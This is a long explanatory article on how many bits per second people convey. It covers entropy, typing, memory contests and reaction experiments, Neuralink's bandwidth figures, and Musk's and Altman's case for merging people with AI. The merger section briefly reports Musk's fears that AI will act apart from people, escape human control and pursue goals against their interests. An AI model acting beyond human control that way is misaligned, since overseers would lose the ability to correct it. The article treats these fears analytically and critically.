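# Slow human information throughput and the bandwidth argument for merging with AI

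## What "bits per second" measures in a person and in a machine link

A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads neural activity to control a machine, stimulates neurons to deliver signals, or does both. Researchers have used BCIs mainly to restore lost functions, for instance by letting paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm.

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, argues that people need a fast two-way link with computers to keep up with artificial intelligence. Fingers are too slow, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2018: "we have a bandwidth problem." The Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) dispute that premise in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimated that human behaviour conveys about ten bits per second, and predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about that rate, so a telephone would be enough. Jiang (2026),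 in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, also starts from the slow human rate but still expects real gains from wider links. The people in this dispute are not always talking about the same quantity.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The unit comes from Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs engineer and mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as a choice from a set of possible messages and measured it by the logarithm of their number. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, such as how a fair coin landed. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and N relays store N bits because they have 2^N possible states. Learning which of eight equally likely keys someone pressed gives three bits, because 2^3 = 8, and three well-chosen yes/no questions would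 identify the key. Shannon left out meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so a "yes" to a marriage proposal carries at most one bit, the same as a "yes" to more tea.

Possibilities are seldom equally likely, and entropy allows for that. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which of several possible outcomes will occur:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here A stands for the possible actions, p(a) is the probability of action a, and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. Eight equally likely keys have an entropy of 3 bits. If one key gets half of all the presses and the other seven share the rest evenly, the entropy falls to 2.4 bits.

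Entropy by itself measures how varied behaviour is, and random fidgeting is very varied. To separate the variation that matters from the rest, Zheng and Meister use mutual information:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A|C) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the context C, such as the instruction or the stimulus, is known. Suppose one of eight lamps lights at random and a person has to press the matching key. If she never errs, the lamp determines the key, so H(A|C) is zero and each press conveys the full 3 bits. If she ignores the lamps and presses at random, H(A) is still 3 bits, but so is H(A|C), and her presses convey no information. If someone calls out fair coin tosses over a bad line and the listener mishears one call in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after each call, so each call conveys 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Dividing the information conveyed by the time taken gives a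 rate, so someone who makes two correct key presses a second conveys 6 bits per second.

### The typist

Zheng and Meister's main example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five characters to a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. English has an entropy of about one bit per character, which gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

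A typist's information rate is the number of keystrokes per second multiplied by the bits each keystroke carries. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits, and a typist making ten keystrokes per second would produce nearly 48 bits per second. English text carries only about one bit per character, because the preceding text makes many letters easy to predict. After a "q" the next letter is almost certainly "u", and after "the typist copied the manuscri" it is almost certainly "p".

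In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated how predictable English text is. For short stretches of text, he used published tables of how often letters, pairs and triples of letters occur. No such tables existed for long stretches, so he had a subject guess each letter of a passage in turn until they got it right, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. In one typical passage of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 right on the first guess.

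To estimate entropy from the guesses, Shannon replaced each letter with the number of guesses the subject had needed, which produced a string of mostly ones. Anyone who would make the same guesses in the same order could recover the passage from these numbers, so they hold the same information as the text. Their frequencies give an upper and a lower bound on the entropy. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter.

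The table gives Shannon's values for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. The last column multiplies each value by ten keystrokes a second.

| What the predictor knows | Bits per character | Typist's apparent rate (bits/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that there are 27 symbols | 4.76 | 48 |
| How common each symbol is | 4.03 | 40 |
| Also the previous symbol | 3.32 | 33 |
| Also the two previous symbols | 3.1 | 31 |
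| How common each word is | 2.14 | 21 |
| The previous 100 letters (human guessers) | 0.6–1.3 | 6–13 |

"One bit per character" is a round number for a reader who has already seen a fair amount of the text. Language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, can now play Shannon's game over much longer stretches. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four of them and got values inside Shannon's bounds at 100 characters. On ordinary web text the figure was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. Poetry stayed well above web text and Wikipedia, so a typist copying verse handles more bits per key than one copying an encyclopaedia. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a model-based estimate of 2.56 nats per token, a token being the short chunk of text that a model handles as one unit.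 That is about 3.7 bits for three or four characters, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. Zheng and Meister treat many of their figures as accurate to within a factor of two.

It is fair to object that the typist could perhaps convey far more if she were not typing English. Zheng and Meister answer that typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to type random characters. They do not say by how much. At 4.76 bits a key, a typist entering random text would exceed ten bits per second unless she slowed to about two keystrokes a second.

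Zheng and Meister define the context C as the manuscript plus everything the typist has typed so far. For the calculation to give one bit per character, H(A) must also take the earlier text into account, though the notation doesn't show this. H(A) is then the uncertainty about the next typed character for someone who has read the text so far but cannot see the manuscript, which is about one bit. H(A|C) is the uncertainty for someone who can also see the manuscript, and it is zero if the typist makes no mistakes.

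### Why a rate needs a task

A person's information rate has no natural value unless a task is specified. Zheng and Meister imagine recording one-second snippets of everything a person does, including every joint movement and sound, and computing the entropy of the recordings. A more precise instrument would give a higher entropy for the same person, because a scratch of the toe has far more distinguishable versions in microns than in centimetres.

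The task determines which differences in a person's behavior count as information. When a typist copies a manuscript, striking a different key counts, but striking the same key in 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not, because the copy comes out identical. The typist's yawns and blinks add next to nothing. When the same person plays the piano, the timing and force of each keystroke also count, because they are part of the performance.

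Jiang describes what this measure leaves out. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn or which learned sequence to use. Each turn also takes fast, finely timed finger placement, grip, muscle coordination and correction by touch. These don't add to the rate because they carry out a decision that has already been counted. The figure of ten bits per second therefore covers only choices that change the outcome and doesn't estimate how much work the nervous system does to carry them out.

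Some vision researchers doubt that the measure applies well beyond such tasks. Lappin and Bell (2021), in *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*, argue that information is a correspondence between changes in one system and changes in another, and that treating it as a thing inside either system causes confusion. They point out that in Shannon's scheme the sender and receiver both know the possible signals beforehand. A person looking out of a window has no such list, and they think a general concept of information should not depend on one. Zheng and Meister concede part of this. Their survey covers activities with some criterion for a correct result, from typing to memory contests and video games, and they say a rate would be hard even to define for dancing or dreaming.

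### Rate and capacity

Channel capacity is the highest information rate a channel can reach with any input. Shannon's example was the teletype, a telegraph that prints text. It has 32 symbols, each able to carry five bits, so a machine that sends ten symbols a second has a capacity of 50 bits per second. The same machine, at the same speed, conveys only about ten bits per second when it sends English and none when it repeats the letter "e".

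People are channels in the same sense. As Zheng and Meister note, a typist whose manuscript is one letter repeated cannot convey much information, however fast she types. Measuring her capacity would require clear handwriting in a language she has practised, good light and a comfortable chair. They think that people come near their capacity only in special conditions, such as professional work or competition, and run well below it the rest of the time. A measured rate is therefore a lower bound on a person's capacity, and a low rate may only mean that the task was undemanding. For machine links, people usually quote the capacity, so the common mistake is to overestimate how much information the link actually carries. A home connection rated at 100 megabits per second keeps that rating when no one is using it.

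### Three things called bandwidth

Much of the confusion about implants comes from the word "bandwidth", which people use for three quantities that Jiang separates. Interface bandwidth is how much raw signal a device can record from the brain, or deliver to it, per second. Decodable neural information is the part of the recorded signal from which software can recover something about what the person perceives, intends or does. Human throughput is how much the whole person can choose, confirm, express or understand per second. A video of someone tossing a coin once a second may take millions of bits per second, but it contains only one bit per second of information about how the coin lands.

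Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes, each sampled 20,000 times a second at a resolution of 10 bits. Neuralink gives the total as about 200 megabits per second, of which the implant's radio can send about one megabit per second. People using the implant have controlled a cursor at around ten bits per second, on a score that counts correct target selections minus errors. That is about twenty million times lower than the rate at the electrodes, and either figure could be quoted as the speed of the link.

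An implant's electrode count is a poor guide even to its raw data rate. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) gives raw rates of 2 to 100 megabits per second for implants with 256 to 1,024 channels, which is below Neuralink's own figure for the N1. BISC, another implant in the survey, sends 100 megabits per second from 65,536 recording sites, half the N1's raw rate from 64 times as many sites.

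Most of the N1's 200 megabits have no bearing on the cursor. An electrode records a jittery voltage with occasional spikes, the brief pulses by which neurons signal. The jitter is unpredictable, so it has high entropy and compresses poorly. Neuralink ran a public contest for software that could losslessly compress its recordings more than 200-fold; zip compressed the sample data 2.2-fold. Karl Martin, chief technology officer of the data science company Integrate.ai, estimated that two- to seven-fold compression was possible, according to Inquirer's *The Neuralink Compression Challenge wants your help*. If he is right, the implant has to discard data, and someone has to decide which data to keep.

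The useful part of a neural signal is usually its spikes. *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019) describes software that picked spikes out of the raw signal in real time, for an earlier prototype that Neuralink tested in rats. A loose filter that let some false spikes through worked better than a strict one that might reject real ones, because the aim was good decoding rather than a tidy record. Recording whether each of 1,024 electrodes detected a spike in each millisecond would take about one megabit per second, roughly what the N1's radio can carry.

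How much of that stream can be decoded depends on what the decoder is meant to detect. Jiang expects wide recordings to pick up much that a person never meant to express, such as an action she prepared and then cancelled, a word she was only reading silently, or her fatigue or mood. All of this is information about the person, but Jiang considers it communication from her only when she selects it and confirms it as hers, a step that takes time even with more electrodes.

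The same three quantities apply to a device that writes into the brain. It may stimulate many sites at once, but the person can tell apart only some of the resulting states, and what she learns from them depends on how they fit with her existing brain and body.

The raw figure is still useful. The signals that matter for a task are scattered across noisy activity in many neurons. Jiang argues that reliably recovering even a few tens of bits per second may therefore take a recording with vastly greater raw bandwidth.

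## The argument that a faster brain link would keep people competitive with AI

Elon Musk has argued for nearly ten years that people should merge with AI, meaning that a person's brain and an AI would be joined so closely that the two act as one agent. The argument is scattered over talks, interviews and posts, but its steps are clear enough:

1. AI will communicate and think vastly faster than people.
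2. People are very slow at getting information out of their heads.
3. The delay lies in fingers and speech, and the thinking behind them runs much faster.
4. A direct link between brain and computer would bypass fingers and speech and so remove the delay.
5. People with such a link would stay useful in a world of AI and keep some hold on what it does.

Musk explained his reasoning most fully to the blogger Tim Urban for the 2017 Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He told Urban that how tightly a person and an AI can combine depends on how fast they communicate. If the connection is slow, the AI will act on its own because the person is "too slow to talk to". An AI that works apart from people is "other", and if it is far more intelligent than they are, its goals may conflict with their interests. Musk thought people would either merge with AI or become something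 like its house cats, and he added that a house cat's life would be a good outcome.

He also wanted the links to be common, so that billions of people, each with an AI extension of themselves, would decide the future together and no small group could monopolise the power. He said that everyone on Superman's home planet has the same abilities, and that the trouble starts only when there is a single Superman with the personality of Hitler. For the same reason, he was in a hurry to have the link before digital superintelligence got far ahead.

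Urban objected that even with a wide link, a computer would still think much faster than its owner. Musk agreed that the link would not solve every problem, but said that raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude would still help. He called this "directionally correct" and said he saw no better direction. At its strongest, then, the argument assumes that a faster link would tie the AI more closely to the person and that there is a lot of speed to gain, but not that the person could match the AI. Nearly all the numbers Musk has given are about speed.

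### Musk's numbers, 2017 to 2026

In February 2017 Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai that computers can communicate at a trillion bits per second and people at about 10. Dezeen, a design magazine, reported the 10 as a limit set by speaking and typing, while ITPro's *Elon Musk*, on the same talk, gives it as the rate at which people can process information. The difference matters because a link that bypasses speech and typing could raise the rate if they are the limit, but would have nothing faster to carry if people process information at only 10 bits per second. Musk stressed the connection between brain and machine, "particularly output", which fits Dezeen's version. Zheng and Meister reached the same figure seven years later, but they disagree with Musk about where the limit lies.

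The trillion bits per second is the speed at which machines can pass any kind of data to each other, while the typist's 10 bits per second count only the choices that change the text. A fairer comparison would apply the same measure to both. At the estimate of about 3.7 bits per token, a language model writing 100 tokens a second would convey about 370 bits per second, or 37 times the typist's rate. Many copies of a model can also run at once. AI is still much faster on this measure, but by a far smaller margin than a hundred billion to one.

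In a September 2018 interview with Joe Rogan, transcribed by The Singju Post, Musk focused on the slow connection between people and their phones. He said people are already cyborgs, because a phone is an extension of its owner with a near-perfect memory. But only a "tiny straw" of information connects the two, he said, and he wanted to turn it into a giant river. He added that output had even got worse, since people used to type with ten fingers and now used two thumbs.

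Musk had become gloomier about control, though. In Dubai he had said that a high-bandwidth link might solve "the control problem and the usefulness problem". He now told Rogan that AI would definitely be outside human control, and that merging seemed probably the best scenario: "If you can't beat it, join it." He hoped AI would become part of billions of people, so that the outcome would be the sum of what they wanted. That is a weaker hope than control, and it depends even more on people actually merging with AI.

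In September 2023, as Neuralink began looking for its first volunteer, Musk posted on X about raising the bandwidth between people, or between people and machines, by a factor of 1,000 or more. Several scientists consulted for MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023) thought an implant would do little to speed up conversation between healthy people. According to the article, speech carries about 40 bits per second in any language, four times the typist's rate.

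Musk's figure for people was much lower by August 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that a person's output averages less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. He said that talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI that could communicate at terabits per second, and that it would get bored waiting for the next few words.

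The calculation treats a token as one bit. At 3.7 bits per token, about 23,000 tokens a day would bring the average up to one bit per second. At five bits per word, it would take about 17,000 words. Someone speaking at 40 bits per second would produce enough for the day in 36 minutes, and someone typing at ten bits per second would do so in 2 hours 24 minutes. So Musk's claim is probably true of a quiet person who writes little and false of a teacher or a call-centre worker. Most people probably average around one bit per second, which is close enough for his purpose.

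A daily average is a poor measure of the link because it includes sleep, meals and all the other hours in which a person has nothing to tell a computer. Someone who talks for half an hour because that is all she has to say would not say more with an implant. If the worry is that an AI has to wait for her, the relevant rate is how fast she communicates while answering, which is ten bits per second or more.

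Musk's targets raise a bigger difficulty. He told Fridman that Neuralink's rates would pass 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years. At one bit per character and five characters per word, a megabit per second is 200,000 words per second. The advanced typist, at 120 words a minute, would need almost 28 hours to type what the link carried in one second. When Fridman asked at what point human experience would change, Musk mentioned 10,000 bits per second, which is still 2,000 words per second. Nobody composes sentences anywhere near that fast, so these can't be rates for language.

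The rates Musk forecast could be for raw signal. But the N1 implant's radio can already send about a megabit per second, so on that reading he was forecasting something Neuralink had already built. He compared the megabit with typing and speaking, which suggests that he meant the rate at which a person conveys information. A megabit per second makes sense as human throughput only if people would send something much richer than words, which he assumes they would.

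He said that he plays podcasts and audiobooks at one and a half times or twice normal speed, and that ordinary speech then sounds painfully slow to him. This is reasonable evidence that a listener can keep up with about twice the usual rate, but it doesn't show whether people could communicate 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster, as he had just asked Fridman to imagine. He accepted that the person at the other end would also need an implant to absorb the signals fast enough.

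Musk's latest prediction is vaguer but easier to meet. On 30 October 2026 he wrote on X that the output of Neuralink's first product, Telepathy, would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* reproduces the post and notes that Neuralink had just reported a preliminary 75 words a minute from one trial participant, well short of the typist's 120. A link that carried 1,000 words a minute would arguably make the prediction true, but that is about 83 bits per second, less than a ten-thousandth of a megabit per second.

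Musk's earlier targets have mostly slipped. In 2017 he told Urban that Neuralink aimed to bring a product for severe brain injuries to market in about four years, and that people without disabilities might be using the technology in eight to ten, depending on regulators. The four years ended in 2021, and in late October 2026 El Español described Telepathy as still lacking regulatory certification. The longer estimate runs to 2027. By 2024 Musk planned to enhance healthy people only after thousands of patients had used the device for years, although he wanted to let those patients communicate faster than people normally do in the meantime.

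In 2017 the Neuralink team measured interfaces by the number of neurons they could record at once, rather than in bits. They told Urban that an interface able to record a million neurons could change the world. The most anyone could record then was about 500, and that number had been doubling every 7.4 years. At that pace it would reach a million near the end of the century, so the plan depended on faster progress.

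### Words as a lossy compression of thought

The merger argument depends on people thinking faster than they can speak or type, since slow output could also reflect slow thought. Musk argues that they do because speech is a lossy compression of thought. Lossy compression discards detail that can't be recovered, as heavily shrinking a photograph does. In his account, the speaker guesses what the listener already knows and compresses a concept into a few syllables. The listener then reconstructs an approximation of the concept while guessing what the speaker meant. Much of the brain's computation goes into this compression and decompression, and some of the concept is always lost.

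Urban uses a horror film to illustrate how putting a thought into words loses information. He leaves the film with a particular impression, but he has only "scary", "creepy" and a few other words to describe it, so he picks the nearest. His friend hears "scary" and thinks of other films that scared her. Musk's example was a bouquet of flowers, which he could picture clearly but would need many words even to approximate. He told Urban that two people with brain implants could exchange the concept itself, uncompressed, in what he called "consensual telepathy".

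Most people will recognise the experience, and the examples show that people have more detail in mind than they express. But the argument for merging with AI depends on how fast a person could select and send that detail, which the examples don't show.

MIT Technology Review gives a better example for Musk's side. A mugging victim may picture her attacker's face clearly but need a long time to describe it to a police artist. A device that could read the picture directly would save her most of that time, and a picture could use far more bandwidth than a sentence. Vikash Gilja, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, told the magazine that Musk thinks a lot about mental imagery and probably imagines a future in which one person's mental picture appears to another. Sending mental pictures is the most plausible use for a megabit link, but it assumes that the pictures contain as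 much detail as they seem to and that a machine could find it. Musk gives no evidence for either assumption in his interviews.

Urban's essay contains evidence against the claim. He cites a graph by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf, which compares the bandwidths of different parts of the nervous system, to show how much faster thinking is than typing and speech. The graph puts thinking at 30 bits per second, which is three times the typist's rate but lower than MIT Technology Review's 40 for speech, so the two estimates must measure different things. If Cerf's number is roughly right, a link that bypassed the fingers would be only about three times as fast as typing, whereas Musk promised "many orders of magnitude" in the same essay.

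By 2024 Musk also saw some good in compression. He told Fridman that having to fit a complicated idea into a few words may force people to work out what is essential in it, and that with a higher data rate they would probably become far more verbose. He compared this with software, saying that his first computer had 8 kilobytes of memory and he thought about every byte, whereas a phone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes, most of it fluff. He pointed out that people still prefer the computer with more memory. But if much of the extra capacity went to fluff, sending a thousand times as much data would not let one person learn a thousand times as much from another.

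He also noticed that people can already communicate more through a slow channel. One well-chosen word may replace ten simple ones, and a meme brings to mind a whole set of associations. This works because the listener already has the associations and the message only has to pick them out, just as a key press carries three bits whatever it triggers. A larger vocabulary and more shared background will therefore speed up understanding without surgery, and an AI that knows its user well could use the same effect.

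### AI as a third layer of the mind

A faster link would not by itself give people a say in what AI does, since AI could still ignore them. To argue that people would have a say, Musk uses an analogy with the brain. He divides it into the limbic system, which he describes as the primitive part behind hunger, lust and fear, and the cortex, which thinks and plans. In his account, the cortex is much smarter but spends most of its effort trying to keep the limbic system happy. He told Rogan that people like having both and that he had never met anyone who wanted to delete either.

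AI would then be a third layer, related to the cortex as the cortex is to the limbic system. It would be far more intelligent than the layers below but would still work for them. Musk suggested to Fridman that in a benign future, AI might simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy, with people supplying the will or purpose. He insisted to Urban that such a layer could feel like part of oneself. Urban reasons that when the AI solved a problem, its owner would think "I got it", and that disagreeing with the AI would feel like being in two minds. He admits he could grasp the idea only for moments at a time.

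The analogy with the brain is the most interesting part of the case, because it answers the objection that a more intelligent thing would never serve a less intelligent one. Musk says the cortex already does this by serving the limbic system. His account of the anatomy is rough, but the argument doesn't much depend on it.

The argument depends on why the cortex serves the limbic system, which Musk attributes to bandwidth. He told Rogan that the outcome could be good if the bandwidth between cortex and AI was high enough that the AI did not in effect separate. But the two parts of the brain also share one body and one blood supply, they evolved together, and neither can survive alone. An AI in a data centre would share none of this with its owner, however fast the link.

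The example may even count against the need for a wide link. Hunger signals little more than that the body needs food, and the cortex then works out where to shop, what to cook and how to pay for it. If the limbic system really directs the cortex, as Musk says, it seems to do so largely with short, simple demands. A person might likewise direct a very capable AI with a few words, provided that the AI was built to care about that person. The AI's motivation would then keep it in service, and bandwidth would be a convenience. Musk could reply that the traffic between cortex and limbic system is richer than urges like hunger suggest, but he would still have to show that this richness makes the cortex obey.

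### Other advocates

The idea of a partnership between people and computers is older than Neuralink. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published a paper called *Man-Computer Symbiosis* in 1960, and Musk also calls his goal "symbiosis". The best-known living advocate after Musk is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argues instead from conflict between species. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, he reasons, they will fight, so everyone should want "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being. He thought that a merge was probably the best-case scenario, and that it had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and feeds determine how they feel. It could take many forms. People might plug electrodes into their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot".

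Altman's essay does not discuss bits per second, and a friendship with a chatbot needs no implant. His version could therefore survive proof that people think at ten bits per second, which Musk's could not easily do. But Altman uses "merge" very loosely. Being influenced by a phone is very different from acting as one agent with it, and a person whose feed decides how she feels has hardly gained control of anything. Altman still held to the gradual version in a later essay, where he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports. His tone has since changed. The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 essay with a post of 1 May 2026 in which he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

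Altman is nonetheless a co-founder, in a personal capacity, of Merge Labs, which wants to build higher-bandwidth brain links. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that OpenAI was joining the company's first funding round. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) places the company among investors and founders who expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Some commentators with no company to promote hold a similar view. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says it is hard to imagine people keeping their collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion of man and machine.

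Merge Labs hopes to avoid pushing electrodes into the brain. Its founders told Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that they would begin with ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, while today's most aggressive implants reach a few millimetres. They would combine it with proteins that attach to neurons and make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. They have not said how they would deliver the proteins. Gene therapy is the likely route, but no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, one of the founders, said the work would probably take many years and still carried much scientific risk. He also said that a device to help people understand and use powerful AI was "equally important as AGI itself", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person across most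 kinds of thinking.

When Merge Labs' founders speak of larger bandwidth, they mean contact with many more neurons in more parts of the brain. This interface bandwidth could rise a thousandfold without a person expressing anything faster. In its announcement, OpenAI also expects AI software to interpret what a person intends from limited and noisy signals, and to adapt to each user. Such a system could be very useful even with a slow link, since the person would supply a few bits of intention and the software would fill in the rest.

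## The measurements behind the figure of ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimated the figure of ten bits per second from existing laboratory results and competition records for twelve activities, without running any experiments of their own. For each activity, they calculated how many bits a person handled per second. The table lists these rates from lowest to highest, as given in the November 2024 preprint of their paper.

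| Activity | What they counted | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits, after 5 minutes of study | 4.9 |
| Choice reactions | The key that matches one of several lamps | about 5 |
| Tetris | Where top players put each piece | about 7 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| StarCraft | A professional player's actions | 10 |
| Fast, accurate arm movements | Hits on small targets | 10–12 |
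| Blindfolded Rubik's cube | The state of the cube, after 5.5 seconds of inspection | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | The order of 52 cards, after 12.74 seconds of study | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Letters per glance | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Syllables | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Drawings on view for half a second | 30–50 |

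The rates run from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with a median near 11, so "ten bits per second" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. That is precise enough for Zheng and Meister, who want to explain why the senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much. Whether people manage 5 or 50 hardly affects a ratio of that size. The difference matters more for brain links, since a device that raised someone from 10 bits per second to 40 would be well worth having. But even 50 bits per second is 20,000 times slower than the megabit per second that Musk forecast.

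In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that picking one of them takes about ten bits because 2^10 = 1,024. At 40 bits per second, she would be picking one of about a trillion strings.

### Memorising against the clock

Information rates are easy to calculate for memory contests because the organisers know exactly how much there was to remember. In 5 Minute Binary, contestants study pages of ones and zeros for five minutes and then write down what they remember. Each random digit carries one bit, so the record of 1,467 digits comes to 1,467 / 300 = 4.9 bits per second. In Speed Cards, contestants memorise the order of a shuffled pack. A pack has 52! possible orders, or about 2^226, so its order carries about 226 bits. The 2018 record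 holder memorised it in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. That is about four cards a second at an average of 4.3 bits each, with the information per card falling from 5.7 bits for the first to zero for the last as fewer cards remain.

Zheng and Meister use these contests to answer the objection that the limits of short-term memory might explain the slow rate, since someone who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded has to remember its state for only about ten seconds. In Speed Cards, recall begins five minutes after the contestant first sees the pack, and the rate is no lower.

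Both rates are calculated correctly, but they count only the time spent studying. Contestants in the binary event have another 15 minutes to write out their answers, and over the full 20 minutes the record comes to 1.2 bits per second. The lower figure is arguably the better measure of how fast a person can take in information and pass it on.

These are also the rates of world champions, who typically memorise items by imagining leaving each one along a route through a familiar neighbourhood. Most people would do far worse. The two records differ by a factor of more than three, which may be partly because the technique suits cards better than digits and partly because it is easier to concentrate for 13 seconds than for five minutes.

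Zheng and Meister's table omits the highest memory rate they discuss. It comes from a 1970 report, which described one person who looked at a pattern of 100 × 100 random dots with one eye for two minutes and, on a different day, fused the memory of it with a pattern shown to the other eye. Storing 10,000 dots in 120 seconds is a rate of 83 bits per second, which Zheng and Meister round to 100.

They doubt the report because the brain merges the signals from the two eyes early in visual processing, and the memory would somehow have to re-enter at that stage. The evidence is also weak, since it comes from a single subject and nobody has published a supporting result since. They also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he flew for 45 minutes and then correctly drew 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he took in about 10,000 bits in 2,700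 seconds, or about 4 bits per second.

### Reactions to a single signal

In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick had people watch between two and ten lamps and press the key that matched whichever one lit up. With ten equally likely lamps, each press conveys 3.3 bits. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four added about as much time as going from four to eight. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later with the choices expressed in bits, and found that reaction time rose linearly with the number of bits. In both experiments, each bit took about 200 milliseconds, a rate of about 5 bits per second. Other experiments have since given rates from a few bits per second to ten.

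Zheng and Meister describe the 5 both as the slope of Hyman's line and as the bits in a choice divided by the reaction time. These can be very different quantities. If reaction time follows a straight line,

T = a + bH

then H is the number of bits in the signal, b is the extra time that each bit costs, and a is the time a response takes even when the person knows what is coming. The average rate is H/T, while the slope gives a rate of 1/b. They agree only if a is zero.

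*Human information processing in complex networks* (Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people watched a row of five squares, one or two of which turned red, and pressed the matching keys. There were fifteen possible patterns, but only some could follow any given pattern. If four patterns could come next, all equally likely, the next one carried 2 bits, and if eight could, it carried 3. Each person responded to 1,500 patterns in a row. Across 177 people, each additional bit slowed the response by 32 milliseconds and raised errors by 0.3 per cent.

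One bit per 32 milliseconds is 31 bits per second, about three times Zheng and Meister's figure and six times Hick's. But this rate is a slope, so it counts only the time each extra bit adds and leaves out the fixed time a response takes even when the pattern is fully expected. If that fixed time is half a second, a 2-bit pattern takes 0.564 seconds, an average of 3.5 bits per second, and a 4-bit pattern takes 0.628 seconds, an average of 6.4. The average would come close to 31 only if every response carried a great many bits. Typists avoid part of the fixed time by reading the next word while their fingers finish the last one, which is probably one reason typing gives a higher rate than pressing a key when a lamp lights.

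Lynn and colleagues also found that the statistics of a sequence don't fully determine how surprising it is to a person. In some of their sequences, every pattern had exactly four possible successors, so every step carried 2 bits. People still responded faster when the next pattern came from the same cluster of related patterns than when the sequence jumped to another cluster. The researchers' explanation is that people blur together what comes next and what tends to come soon after. According to their model, 10 per cent of subjects had exact expectations, 21 per cent had expectations that didn't resemble the real sequence at all, and most were in between.

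A person with inexact expectations always meets more surprise, on average, than the sequence contains. Inexact expectations also make the figure of 31 bits per second less certain. If people underestimate the differences between probabilities, a pattern that is half as likely as another will seem more than half as likely to them, so 32 milliseconds may correspond to less than one bit of surprise as they experience it.

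In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues estimated a much lower figure of 3 to 4 bits per second. This was for cognitive control, the processes people use to select the information that matters and act on it. They showed 30 people one, three or five arrows for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, then replaced the arrows with a mask of diamond shapes to cut off processing. They asked which way most of the arrows pointed. With one arrow, people were right 96 per cent of the time even at the shortest exposure. With three arrows pointing one way and two the other, they were right 56 per cent of the time at a quarter of a second, where guessing would give 50, and 75 per cent at two seconds.

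Wu and colleagues assumed that people looked at three of the five arrows at random and repeated this until all three pointed the same way. With a three-to-two split, one attempt in ten succeeds, so a person scans 30 arrows on average. The model fitted the accuracy scores best at a speed of about 11 arrows a second. The researchers took the logarithm of that speed, log₂ 11, and reported a mean of 3.45 bits per second.

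The score of 3.45 is not a rate in Shannon's sense, because doubling the scanning speed would raise it only to 4.45, not to 6.9. If each arrow counts as one bit, because it points left or right, the same scanning speed comes to 11 bits per second, in the middle of Zheng and Meister's list. If only the answers count, the rate is far lower, since a choice between left and right carries at most one bit. In the easiest condition, a single arrow shown for a quarter of a second, people took 526 milliseconds to answer and were right 96 per cent of the time, which gives about 1.4 bits per second. The study is good evidence that people slow down badly when they have to reconcile conflicting signals, but its 3.45 isn't comparable with the typist's 10.

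Psychologists in the 1950s also measured how many bits a single judgement carries, for instance when someone identifies which of several tones she has just heard. Lappin and Bell put the average across many such studies at around 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six alternatives apart. Converting this to a rate requires knowing how quickly people make the judgements. Two a second would give 5 bits per second, the same as Hick's figure.

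### Movements and video games

Paul Fitts, another psychologist of the 1950s, applied the same idea to movement. He had people move their forearms as fast as they could between small target areas, and he measured the difficulty of each movement as

log₂(2A/W)
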